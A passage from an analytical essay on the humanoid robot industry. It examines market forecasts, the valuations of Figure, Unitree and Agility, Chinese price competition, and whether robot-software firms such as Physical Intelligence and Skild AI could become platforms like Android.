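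Forecasts for 2026 differ far more, even though they cover a single year.

| Forecaster | When | Humanoids sold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | January 2026 | 14,000 (China only) |
| UBS | early 2026 | 30,000 |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 50,000 (China only) |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 75,000, raised from 51,000 |

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of humanoid robot shipments in China twice in six months, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). When UBS published its long-range forecast in June 2025, it expected 15,000 sales that year, but it later counted 18,600. The near-term forecasts have mostly been too low, which supports the optimists.

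But the buyers so far differ from those in the long-range forecasts. According to Wall Street Insights' *Goldman Sachs' research on humanoid robots in China* (2026), most of the robots sold in 2025 went to research, training, education and entertainment. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attributes the growth in 2026 to a faster shift from demonstrations to commercial use. A month earlier, Interact Analysis credited subsidies, strategic partnerships and small trials instead. Interact's explanation fits better with Goldman's view in December that industrial trials still lie ahead. Universities that buy robots to study walking are real customers, but there are a limited number of them, and their purchases are weak evidence of whether a warehouse will buy a thousand robots.

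Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot. Installations have roughly doubled in ten years. Goldman expects humanoid sales in 2030 to exceed today's sales of all industrial robots, a level that industry took half a century to reach.

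That would be fast but not unheard of. Going from 75,000 robots in 2026 to 6.5 million in 2035 requires growth of 64% a year, and electric car sales grew at about that rate in the ten years to 2021, from roughly 50,000 to 6.6 million. But the comparison makes the humanoid forecast look more plausible than it is, because drivers already knew what a car was for, governments subsidized many of the purchases, and the cars worked.

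Activant Capital's base case is a market of $153 billion for all kinds of robot in 2030. If the 890,000 humanoids that Goldman expects that year sell for about $25,000 each, they will bring in $22 billion, a seventh of Activant's total. So even with Goldman's raised forecast, most spending on robots in 2030 would go on other machines. Activant also points out that Figure's valuation of $39 billion was higher than Goldman's $38 billion forecast for the whole humanoid market in 2035. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company's value covers many years of profit and a market forecast covers one year of sales. It has also become weaker since Goldman raised its forecast.

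### From world wages to one company's profit

The largest forecasts start from total wages. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley multiplies about 4 billion workers by $10,000 each to reach $40 trillion, roughly a third of the world's economic output, according to Maliarenko's summary of a Barron's article. This is probably the source of the $40 trillion that Sapphire Ventures quotes. Citi puts labour's share of world output at over 50%, which would make the total about $60 trillion, or $20 trillion more than Jonas's estimate.

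Nvidia's Jensen Huang has used $50 trillion as the size of the manufacturing and logistics industries that he expects physical AI to transform, though other people often repeat it as the size of the market for physical AI. The figure must refer to the industries' total sales, because manufacturers worldwide add only about $17 trillion a year to the value of the materials they buy. Total sales count the same steel when the mill sells it, again when a parts maker does, and again in the finished car. Robot makers cannot compete for most of those sales.

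The steps below go from wages to one company's profit. The first line comes from Jonas, the last uses the average margin of American machinery companies, and the percentages in between are only illustrations.

| Step | Assumption | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| World wages | 4 billion workers at $10,000 | $40 trillion |
| Wages for physical work | 40% of all wages | $16 trillion |
| Tasks that robots can do reliably | 20% of physical work | $3.2 trillion |
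| Tasks that employers hand over | half of those | $1.6 trillion |
| What customers pay for the robots' work | half of the wages replaced | $800 billion |
| What robot makers receive | half of what customers pay | $400 billion |
| Sales of one leading maker | 20% of the market | $80 billion |
| Its operating profit | 16% of sales | $13 billion |

**Tasks.** Most jobs mix tasks a robot might do with tasks it can't. A hotel cleaner makes beds, but also notices a leaking tap and deals with guests. A robot that takes over a third of the tasks saves the hotel a third of the wages only if the hotel can rearrange the remaining work among fewer people. Bank of America's analysts say today's humanoids manage few tasks, partly because they have short battery life, handle unfamiliar situations poorly and break down too often for round-the-clock use.

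A robot that costs $25,000 and lasts five years costs $5,000 a year before repairs, electricity and supervision. Hundreds of millions of people earn less than that. The robot's speed matters as much as its price. A robot that does the work of two people, as Goldman assumed, costs $2,500 a year for each worker it replaces, while one that works at half a person's speed costs $10,000, which is Jonas's figure for the average worker's annual pay.

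**Price.** Competition will push prices down towards the makers' costs, and Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Competition from other kinds of robot also limits the price. Amazon already has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and hardly any of them are humanoid. Citi earlier forecast $7 trillion, but its *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) warns that the human shape may not suit many uses of physical AI.

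**Revenue and profit.** Customers also pay for installation, repairs, electricity and often separate software, so the robot maker receives only some of what they spend, and it has to buy parts with that. Goldman estimates that each humanoid needs $3,000 to $6,000 or more of chips, which is 14% to 29% of the maker's revenue at a price of $21,000. Bank of America expects actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, to make up about half of the cost of parts in 2030.

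These steps reduce $40 trillion to $13 billion of profit, which is still a lot for one company. At the machinery multiple, $80 billion of sales would make the leading maker worth about $270 billion, so showing that the first number is absurdly large is not enough to rule out a very valuable robot maker. But the estimate depends on six guesses multiplied together. The leader's sales would be $14 billion if all six percentages between wages and its sales were a quarter lower, and $305 billion if they were all a quarter higher.

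### How much of the benefit innovators keep

In the example, customers save $800 billion a year and all the robot makers together earn $64 billion, about 7% of the combined benefit. That share may be high by historical standards. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) compared productivity growth with profits in American business from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. An innovator's extra profit fades as competitors copy the idea.

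At 2.2%, the robot makers in the example would earn about $19 billion, less than 5% of their sales and a lower margin than that of American auto-parts makers. At the auto-parts multiple of 0.8, the leading robot maker would be worth $64 billion, less than a quarter of its value at the machinery multiple, for the same number of robots sold. The margin comparison is rough because Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on capital, and robot makers would earn that normal return too.

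The usual reply is that 2.2% is an average and that companies with strong network effects keep far more. Facebook is a good example. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) offered Americans money to give up online services and found that in 2017 the typical user wanted about $38 to go without Facebook for a month, or roughly $450 a year. Facebook took in about $84 per user in the United States and Canada that year and kept about half as operating profit. That profit was about 8% of the combined value, nearly four times Nordhaus's average.

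In the same experiments, however, the typical person wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, while Google's American revenue was roughly $200 per person, a little over 1% of that. Google still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. So a company can become enormous with a small share of the benefit, provided the benefit is large enough and the company serves most of the market at little extra cost per user. A robot maker cannot serve new customers that cheaply. The argument for a high share is much stronger for a company that supplies software to many robot makers, if one ever becomes as hard to replace as Facebook or Google.

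### The forecasters' interests

Banks earn fees when robot companies sell shares and commissions when investors trade them. Goldman discloses in Du and Isayama's report that it does business with companies it covers, and that it pays analysts partly out of profits that include investment banking. In the year to October 2023, it had provided investment banking services to 62% of the companies whose shares it rated a buy and 44% of those it rated a sell. The gap might mean that analysts favor clients, or that healthy companies raise more money and deserve better ratings. Du certified that her pay did not depend on the views in the report.

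Goldman sent its August 2026 forecast to clients with a list of companies that would benefit from physical AI. Morgan Stanley invites readers of its $5 trillion forecast to ask a financial adviser for the full report. Readers find a large market more interesting than a small one, and analysts face no penalty for being wrong about 2050. Many earlier forecasts of growth markets were too optimistic even when analysts could be held to them. Morgan Stanley's share-price targets, which clients can check within a year, are more cautious. Humanoids made up only 14% of its target for Tesla at the end of 2025, and its earlier target for Alphabet included only a quarter of Waymo's supposed potential.

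Conflicts of interest don't fully explain the banks' forecasts. Banks with similar businesses differ threefold or more about 2050, and their forecasts for 2026 were, if anything, too low. Du and Isayama wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question whether a general-purpose robot could handle household work such as caring for the elderly. Companies outside banking have interests too. Roland Berger advises industrial firms on new markets, and Nvidia sells chips for robots. Interact Analysis sells its research to companies deciding how many parts to make, which gives it more reason to be accurate about the next few years. That is a reason to give extra weight to its 2035 forecast, which is the lowest, though it could be too low, as AT&T's forecast for mobile phones was.

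The forecasts are also not fully independent of one another, because analysts rely on the same companies' production plans. UBS treated robot makers' expansion plans, including Tesla's plan for a line that can build a million Optimus robots a year, as a sign of confidence in future demand. A robot maker can then use the bank's forecast to raise money for its factory before any customer has ordered a robot.

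## Humanoid robot makers: Figure and Unitree

Figure and Unitree are probably the two most valuable companies that mainly make humanoid robots. In late October 2026, investors valued Figure at about $39 billion and Unitree at about $40 billion. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, sells thousands of small robots a year at a profit, and its shares trade in Shanghai. Figure, based in California, is private and has named only two customers. It wants to rent out robots that can do a person's job in a factory or a home.

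### Figure's price has stood still

Figure's valuation dates from September 2025, when Nvidia, Intel Capital and others bought more than $1 billion of new shares. Koetsier reports in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* that Figure shipped roughly 150 robots that year. At that number, its valuation came to about $260 million per robot.

On 7 October 2026 The Information reported, citing one person, that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure, which was seeking a valuation of about $38 billion before the new money. IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, described this as the same valuation as the year before. It would be slightly lower than the $39 billion valuation after the 2025 round, which included the money raised, but both numbers are rounded, so the difference may mean nothing. Figure built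 most of its robots in the intervening year, so the flat valuation suggests that the 2025 investors had already paid for that progress.

Neither company has announced the investment. Jensen Huang, who drove Nvidia's investments in start-ups, has since suddenly resigned as its chief executive. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* raises doubts about whether Nvidia will keep making such deals.

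In September 2026 Figure also committed $3.5 billion to Nscale, a cloud computing company, when Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in its history, according to *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026). The commitment is weak evidence of what Figure will actually spend. Nvidia has invested in both companies and makes the chips Nscale would rent to Figure. Nscale was preparing to list its shares and could count the commitment as contracted revenue, and the first chips are not due until late 2027.

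Two months later Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, told staff that the company had more than $2 billion in cash, according to Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026). Figure had raised $1.9 billion and earns very little, so it cannot have that much without new money. It may have closed a round without announcing it, or Adcock may have been counting money that investors have promised.

### What Figure's robots do

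Figure wrote in the first half of 2026 that its factory had gone from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350 of the current model, Figure 03. One an hour around the clock would be 8,760 a year, but Figure has not kept up that pace. Adcock announced the 1,000th Figure 03 in early November, at least five months after the 350th. If that robot had just been built, Figure had been making about four a day, a sixth of the hourly rate. Koetsier estimated that shipments doubled every month in the spring, from 60 in February to perhaps 240 in April, and that growth evidently stopped. Slowing down may have been sensible, since a company gains little by building thousands of robots before they can do paid work.

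Figure uses most of its robots internally, for research, data collection, housework trials and developing commercial uses. Adcock said in November that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Figure's named customers are BMW and Catalyst Brands, an American retail group. Early in 2025 Adcock said that a "fleet" of Figure robots was doing end-to-end work for BMW, but BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited chore. The trial lasted 11 months, and Figure later said the robot had worked about 1,250 hours in total, or about eight months of work for one person. BMW Group considers the trial a success and is bringing Figure 03 to the same plant to arrange parts in the order the assembly line needs them. That decision is the best commercial evidence Figure has, but it still amounts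 to very little revenue. If Figure rented out all thousand robots at $1,000 a month, it would collect $12 million a year, and its valuation would be more than 3,000 times that.

Figure's larger and harder goal is to put robots in homes. In September it reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where they had not trained. That is a real result on a tough test, but an owner wants several chores done in a row. If each chore succeeded 56% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish five in a row only about 6% of the time. Adcock hopes that a Figure robot will manage hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, though he has said he can't promise it, and he expects to sell to consumers only after proving that the robots are safe. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, is suing the company, alleging that it fired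 him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Figure's investors would answer that today's success rate matters less than how quickly it rises. The company trains its software on 37.5 million videos uploaded by people in 112 countries, and each software improvement reaches every robot at once. If more data keeps making robots better, as it did with language models, a thousand robots could move quickly from trials to paid work.

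### How many rented robots the price requires

Sacra estimates that Figure charges about $1,000 per robot per month, including maintenance, support and software updates. Activant Capital uses that price to work backward from a valuation to the number of robots Figure would need. It assumes that Figure goes public in 2028 or 2029 at 15 times yearly revenue, so a $39 billion valuation would require $2.6 billion in yearly revenue. At $12,000 per robot per year, Figure would need about 215,000 robots working for paying customers. The table extends the calculation to higher valuations and to the revenue multiples of American software and machinery companies.

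| Value of Figure | Robots needed at 15 times revenue | At the software multiple (11.4) | At the machinery multiple (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 billion | 0.22 million | 0.29 million | 0.94 million |
| $200 billion | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 4.8 million |
| $300 billion | 1.7 million | 2.2 million | 7.3 million |

The first row sets too low a target, because investors who bought in at a $39 billion valuation would have earned nothing. For them to earn 15% a year, Figure has to be worth about $68 billion by late 2029. At 15 times revenue, that takes about 380,000 robots, and more once Figure sells new shares.

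Figure designed its first production line for up to 12,000 robots a year and set a goal of building 100,000 over four years. Adcock now says the factory could build about 40,000 a year at full rate. If each robot lasts five years, that output would eventually keep 200,000 in service, close to the number needed to justify Figure's $39 billion valuation. A $300 billion valuation would require eight such factories.

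Figure also has to pay for every robot before it collects any rent on it. Figure says its current model costs 90% less than the previous one, but it doesn't publish the cost. At $20,000 each, 215,000 robots would cost $4.3 billion to build, twice the cash Adcock reported, and 1.7 million would cost more than $30 billion. A bank might lend much of that against rental contracts, as lenders do for aircraft, once it knows how long the robots last.

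Figure would need fewer robots if it charged a higher rent, and $1,000 a month is very cheap for a machine that can do a person's job. At that rent, a robot working 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts, would cost its user $3 an hour, while an American warehouse worker costs an employer at least $20. At $3,000 a month, Figure would need only about 70,000 robots to be worth $39 billion and 560,000 to be worth $300 billion. Customers would pay that rent if the robot were as reliable as the worker and no competitor offered a similar one for less. The second condition is more doubtful, mostly because of Unitree and other Chinese makers.

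### Unitree's sales and its buyers

Unitree's revenue grew from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.7 billion in 2025, according to a Chinese state media report (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*). The company shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about a third of the world total and 37 times as many as Figure, and it also sells four-legged robots. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.82 billion yuan ($273 million), up 56% from the same period in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*).

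Unitree's third quarter was weaker. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* provides the 2026 figures in the table, and the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 391 million yuan | 665 million yuan | +70% |
| Research and development | 36 million yuan | 127 million yuan | +250% |
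| Net profit | 136 million yuan | 113 million yuan | −17% |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 17% | |

Profit fell because Unitree is spending heavily on research into AI models for its robots. Without the extra research cost, profit would have risen by about 40%, still more slowly than sales. Selling costs also tripled from a year earlier to 230 million yuan in the first nine months, rising from 6.5% of revenue to 13%, according to 金融界's *财报“不好看”，宇树科技股价下跌！王兴兴说* (2026).

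Unitree's list prices have dropped steeply with each new model. Its first full-sized humanoid, the H1, cost about $90,000 in 2023. The smaller G1 followed at $16,000 in 2024 and the R1 at $5,900 in 2025. Buying an R1 costs about as much as renting a Figure robot for six months. The machines are not equivalent, since the G1's arms can lift only two or three kilograms. If humanoids made up half of Unitree's 2025 revenue, the average one sold for about $23,000.

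Universities, schools and research laboratories have bought most of Unitree's humanoids. Others go to companies that put on shows. Unitree's robots danced on Chinese television's New Year gala in 2025. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that companies and institutions installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). He estimated that only a few thousand of them do any work and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Zhou sells parts to the industry, so he has no obvious reason to understate how many humanoids are working.

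At the closing price on 29 October, investors valued Unitree at about 110 times its yearly revenue, more than three times the highest multiple reported for Anduril. For investors at that price to earn 10% a year until the end of 2035, the company would have to be worth about $95 billion by then. At the machinery multiple, that would require $27 billion of revenue, or growth of 62% a year for nine years. Unitree is growing at about that rate now, but from a very small base. Tesla grew faster, by 75% a year from 2010 to 2020, but hardly any other manufacturer has. At the software multiple, Unitree would need to grow by 42% a year.

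### What Unitree's first day of trading shows

| 2026 | Share price | Value of Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the share offering | 150.80 yuan | 61 billion yuan |
| First trade, 19 August | 1,100 yuan | 445 billion yuan |
| Close, 19 August | 845 yuan | 342 billion yuan |
| Lowest price, 15 October | 404 yuan | 163 billion yuan |
| Close, 29 October | 662 yuan | 268 billion yuan |

Newspapers reported that Unitree was worth about $66 billion when its shares began trading, as in TechNode's *Unitree debuts in Shanghai at a market value of about RMB445 billion* (2026). That figure is the price of the first few shares traded multiplied by the total number of shares, nearly all of which were not for sale. Unitree offered 40 million new shares, 10% of the total. The founder and earlier investors must wait at least a year before selling, as must the strategic investors who received some of the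 new shares, including the AI company DeepSeek and China's social security fund. Almost ten million accounts applied for the remaining new shares and received less than one in 5,000 of the shares they asked for.

With so few shares on sale, the keenest buyers set the price. Investors who thought Unitree was worth 300 yuan a share didn't buy, and China makes short selling very difficult, so they had even less influence on the price than pessimists have on Tesla's. The offering price was also low. Chinese regulators have long discouraged companies from setting high offering prices, so large first-day gains are common. The memory-chip maker CXMT rose more than 471% on the first morning of its listing in July, slightly more than Unitree's gain at the close. A jump of that size therefore shows very little about humanoids in particular.

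Unitree's first day of trading shows that many people will pay a high price for shares in a robot company with their own money. Figure, by contrast, negotiated its price with a few large buyers, who took less than 3% of the company. Some of them also sell it chips or computing. But Unitree received only 150.80 yuan for each new share and could not have raised money at 1,100 yuan. The price after ten weeks is better evidence than the first-day price, although the shares fell by 63% and then rose by 64% in that time without any comparable change in the business. A stronger test will come from August 2027, when earlier shareholders can begin to sell.

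### Chinese price competition

Activant Capital argues that if a company's main advantage is building the machine, a Chinese manufacturer will copy the machine for a fraction of the cost, as iRobot's rivals did with the Roomba. Adcock says Figure's closest competitor is "the collective China."

Unitree's margins suggest that the pressure is already reaching China's own makers. According to Yicai Global, two research firms found that AgiBot, a Shanghai company, shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026, so Unitree lost first place before its shares began trading. In October 2025 another Chinese company, Noetix, launched a child-sized humanoid for 9,998 yuan, about $1,400. That robot is closer to a toy than to a worker, but its price shows how cheaply companies can now make a walking robot.

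The Chinese government is worried about this too. In November 2025 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, counted more than 150 humanoid makers in the country, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. It warned of a bubble and said a flood of near-identical robots would leave less room for research. The state still supports the industry. Regulators approved Unitree's listing in a record 104 days, and investment arms linked to state companies bought shares in it. But too many companies making the same product is a common way for Chinese industries to lose money. The world installed a record amount of solar power in 2024, yet several of the largest Chinese solar manufacturers each lost around a billion dollars or more that year because the industry had built too many factories.

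Investors in robot makers have three counterarguments, which don't all favour the same companies. The most general is that large makers buy parts more cheaply and spread research costs over more robots, so most of the 150 makers could disappear and leave a few profitable survivors, as may be happening with Chinese electric cars. Unitree also keeps costs down by making more than 90% of its core components itself. But scale favours the companies that already sell the most, which are Chinese.

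Safety rules could keep makers of cheap robots out of workplaces. Factory robots usually stand behind a fence, and an emergency stop cuts their power. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so it needs another way to stop safely. International standards bodies are still writing the rules for robots that balance. Certification will take money and time, which will hurt the weakest makers. But it is unlikely to protect one company the way surgical approvals and training protect Intuitive Surgical, because any competent maker, including Unitree, can meet a general standard.

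Trade barriers would help Figure most, though they would not protect it from Tesla, another American company. The United States already keeps Chinese driving software out of new cars, and in September 2025 its Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots threaten national security, a process that often ends in tariffs. American wages are among the highest in the world, so a protected American market could be worth more than a larger unprotected one elsewhere. But protection could also raise costs for American makers, which buy many of their parts from China. Morgan Stanley has estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers and $46,000 with them.

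Makers that sell humanoids as hardware will probably earn thin margins, though the largest Chinese ones may earn enough to do well. Figure can avoid thin margins only if its software makes its robots clearly more useful than cheap ones and American customers who could buy either will pay more for Figure's.

### The big market delusion

The "big market delusion" is Cornell and Damodaran's term for the sector-wide overpricing that also caught investors in self-driving cars. A large new market attracts many founders, who tend to be more confident than most people, and investors who believe in them. Each company's founders and investors study it closely and think less about its rivals. Nobody has to add up the companies' valuations, so nobody notices when the total exceeds what the market can support.

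Suppose ten companies are competing for a market in which one will win and be worth $100 billion. Investors who give each company a 20% chance will pay $20 billion for each, ignoring any discount for the years of waiting. Each price is easy to defend on its own, but together they come to $200 billion for one $100 billion winner, because the ten chances add up to 200%. Prices fall later because too many companies share the sales, even when sales grow as predicted. The prices allow too little for failure across the group, so the common defence that a start-up's price already allows for failure does not justify them.

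Investors can test whether a sector is overpriced by working out how much revenue each company's price requires, adding up the results and comparing the total with a forecast of the market. Cornell and Damodaran did this for online advertising and judged that the companies' combined prices required too much revenue. Online advertising then grew enormously, and Google and Facebook turned out to be worth far more than investors had paid, while many smaller companies disappointed. So the test depends on the market forecast, and it can't identify which companies will succeed.

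A third humanoid maker, Agility Robotics, now has a public price. It listed on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 at a value of $2.5 billion. It has the longest commercial record of any humanoid maker, but in the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and its revenue was $174,362. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's largest order, $300 million for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027, comes from a related party. At $300,000 a robot, the price presumably includes years of service.

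The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return until the end of 2035. It uses $210 billion for Tesla's humanoid business, the lower of the analysts' estimates discussed earlier.

| | Value now | Value needed in 2035 | Revenue needed at the machinery multiple | At the software multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $39 billion | $92 billion | $27 billion | $8 billion |
| Unitree | $40 billion | $94 billion | $27 billion | $8 billion |
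| Agility | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The three specialists | $82 billion | $192 billion | $56 billion | $17 billion |
| Tesla's Optimus | $210 billion | $495 billion | $144 billion | $43 billion |
| All four | $292 billion | $687 billion | $200 billion | $60 billion |

Goldman Sachs's latest forecast puts the 2035 market at $138 billion. To justify their valuations, the three specialists would need 40% of it at the machinery multiple or 12% at the software multiple. Those shares are optimistic for three companies out of more than 150, but not implausible. If the market is only $15 billion, as Interact Analysis expects, they would need more than the entire market at either multiple.

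With Optimus included, the four companies would need about 145% of the market Goldman forecasts if valued at the machinery multiple, and 44% if valued at the software multiple. Their combined valuations therefore make sense only if the market is far larger than Goldman expects or if humanoid makers earn software-like margins, which price competition in China makes unlikely. Tesla's valuation accounts for most of the excess.

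The comparison is somewhat unfair to Figure, because Goldman seems to count only robot sales. At Figure's rent of $1,000 a month, a robot that sells for $21,000 would bring in $60,000 over five years. If all of the roughly 17 million humanoids that Goldman's forecast implies for the end of 2035 were rented at that rate, customers would pay about $200 billion a year. Competition would probably push the rent down, though, since a $21,000 robot that lasts five years costs its owner only $350 a month before repairs.

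There is also a real chance that the market will be much larger than any central forecast, and investors are right to pay something for that chance. However, the table leaves out nearly all of the Chinese makers and several well-funded American and European ones, so the true total is higher. Koetsier reports that OpenAI is making a humanoid too. Each new entrant with a high valuation raises the total revenue that investors are counting on, but it won't lead customers to buy more robots.

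## Robot software and the comparison with Android: Physical Intelligence and Skild AI

Figure and Unitree build robots and train software for them. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI train robot foundation models for machines that other companies make. Their investors hope that one of these models will become the standard software for robots, as Android did for phones, and that its owner will avoid the price competition that robot makers face.

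### Prices and revenue

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. Its valuation rose from $2.4 billion in November 2024 to $5.6 billion a year later and $11.5 billion in 2026, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*. In late October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also said the company had no revenue yet. The investors negotiating to lead the round, Avenir and Lux Capital, already own shares. They know the company well, but a higher price also raises the value of their shares, so their offer is weaker evidence of the company's worth than an offer from a new investor would be.

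Skild AI, based in Pittsburgh, does have revenue. In September 2026 it said its run-rate revenue had reached $100 million, compared with about $30 million of revenue in 2025, according to Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. It had raised $1.4 billion that January at a $14 billion valuation, more than three times its value seven months earlier. The January valuation is about 140 times the September run-rate revenue, a higher multiple than Unitree's.

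It isn't clear what Skild's customers are paying for. The company says its software runs on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies. Even with 999 robots, revenue of $100 million a year would be about $100,000 per robot, more than twice the annual cost of an American warehouse worker on one shift. Activant Capital assumes that robot software will rent for about $500 a month, which would bring in about $6 million a year from 999 robots. Skild's figure probably includes engineering work, hardware or contracts for robots it has yet to supply. Revenue from engineering work should be valued at a much lower multiple than revenue from software subscriptions, because each new project needs more engineers.

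### The platform argument

Software platforms can become very valuable because several advantages reinforce one another. Another copy of Windows costs Microsoft almost nothing, so most of the revenue from each extra customer is profit. Network effects bring in more customers, since programmers write for the system with the most users and their programs attract more users. Switching costs keep those customers, who would have to replace their programs and learn new habits if they left. A company whose platform wins most of the market can set the standard that other companies build for and charge them for access.

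Supporters of robot software think this could happen again. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) compares robotics with language software, where a developer with an idea for an app rents an existing model instead of training one. Robot developers still have to build most of the software themselves. If one model could serve them all, its owner would spread the training cost over every robot in use, and each robot would supply data that improves the model for the others. Price competition among robot makers would also help the model's owner, because cheaper robots mean more customers for the software, just as cheap personal computers helped Microsoft.

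| | Software platform (Windows, Android) | Robot software company (Physical Intelligence, Skild AI) | Robot maker (FANUC, Unitree) | Fleet operator (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more customer | Almost nothing | Computing, new training data and often engineering help | A machine, and often its installation | A share of a car, its upkeep and remote staff |
| Network effects | Strong, because users attract programs and programs attract users | Possible, if one customer's data improves other customers' robots | Weak | Moderate within a city, where a denser fleet shortens waits |
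| Switching costs | High | Low so far | Low for humanoids, higher in factories built around one make | Low for riders |
| Control of a standard | Yes | Not yet, and several rivals give their models away | No | No, though permits keep some rivals out |

Robot software companies are closer to a software platform than the other two kinds of company are, but they do not yet have any of the four advantages. Their marginal cost is low but not negligible. Suppose a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour and can control four robots at once. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year then needs $2,000 of computing, a third of the $6,000 a year that a $500 monthly fee would bring in. Sacra points out that adapting the model to each customer also costs money and that nothing yet guarantees software-like margins.

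The evidence for network effects is encouraging but incomplete. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots in the San Francisco area, reported that remote staff had to step in half as often after Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's general training. This shows that Weave's data helps Weave. For a network effect, the data must also help other customers, such as a warehouse, and customers must let Physical Intelligence train on their data even though this would improve their competitors' robots.

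Switching costs look low. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, is a partner of Physical Intelligence and also a launch partner for a rival model from Runway, a company best known for generating video. A customer that tests both can move to whichever is better or cheaper. Switching may become harder as customers build procedures around one supplier's tools, but the companies that sell language models have found that business customers switch easily.

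### How Android made money

Google bought Android in 2005 for about $50 million, before it had any revenue. Activant Capital says that investors price Physical Intelligence as the Android of physical AI, and it thinks the analogy fits. But a $20 billion valuation for Physical Intelligence is more than 200 times what Google paid for Android, even after adjusting for inflation.

Google gave Android to phone makers for free. Companies that could not write an operating system as good as Apple's adopted it, and it soon ran on most of the world's smartphones. Google made money from search advertising on those phones and from app sales, of which it usually took 30%. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install its search and browser, a condition for which the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in 2018. In 2016, a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google, told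 a court that Android had brought in $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit.

Android was worth far more to Google than to Android's founders because Google already had advertisers. A robot software company that gives its model away needs something else to sell, and each option has problems.

- **Advertising and shopping.** A home robot could reorder detergent when it runs low and collect a commission. That would suit Amazon, but a robot arm in a factory sees no advertisements and does no shopping.
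- **A store for skills.** Developers could sell a program for folding towels, and the platform could take a share. But the latest robot models can learn some tasks from a single demonstration. The better they get at this, the less reason anyone has to buy a skill.
- **Computing.** A company could give away the model and charge for the chips or the cloud service that runs it. This is the most plausible replacement for search, and it favours Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which already sell those things.

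Physical Intelligence has no such business, so it will have to charge for the model itself. Windows is therefore a closer comparison than Android. Microsoft charged computer makers for every copy, and they paid because their customers wanted programs that ran only on Windows. Microsoft later tried to charge phone makers for software too, but lost to Android, which was free. A paid platform is in trouble if a company with another source of income gives away something comparable before customers are locked in.

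Robotics already has a limited free standard, the Robot Operating System, a collection of open-source software that connects a robot's sensors, motors and programs. Researchers and many companies use it, and it has been in wide use for more than a decade without making anyone rich. In 2022 Alphabet's robot software company, Intrinsic, bought the commercial arm of the group that maintained it. Intrinsic is now part of Google and announced an open-source approach to physical AI in September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic*).

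### Do robot models improve predictably with data?

Investors put billions of dollars into language-model companies with little revenue partly because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes predictably with the amount of data and computing used to train it. If scaling laws also hold for robots, a company can estimate what its next model will be able to do before paying to train it.

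The most detailed evidence comes from Generalist AI, a competitor founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. It raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, according to Dotson (2026), in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. In November 2025 the company announced GEN-0, a model it had trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. It also trained versions on smaller parts of the data, then gave each version the same extra training on particular tasks. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the results followed a power law:

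error = (D_c ÷ D)^α

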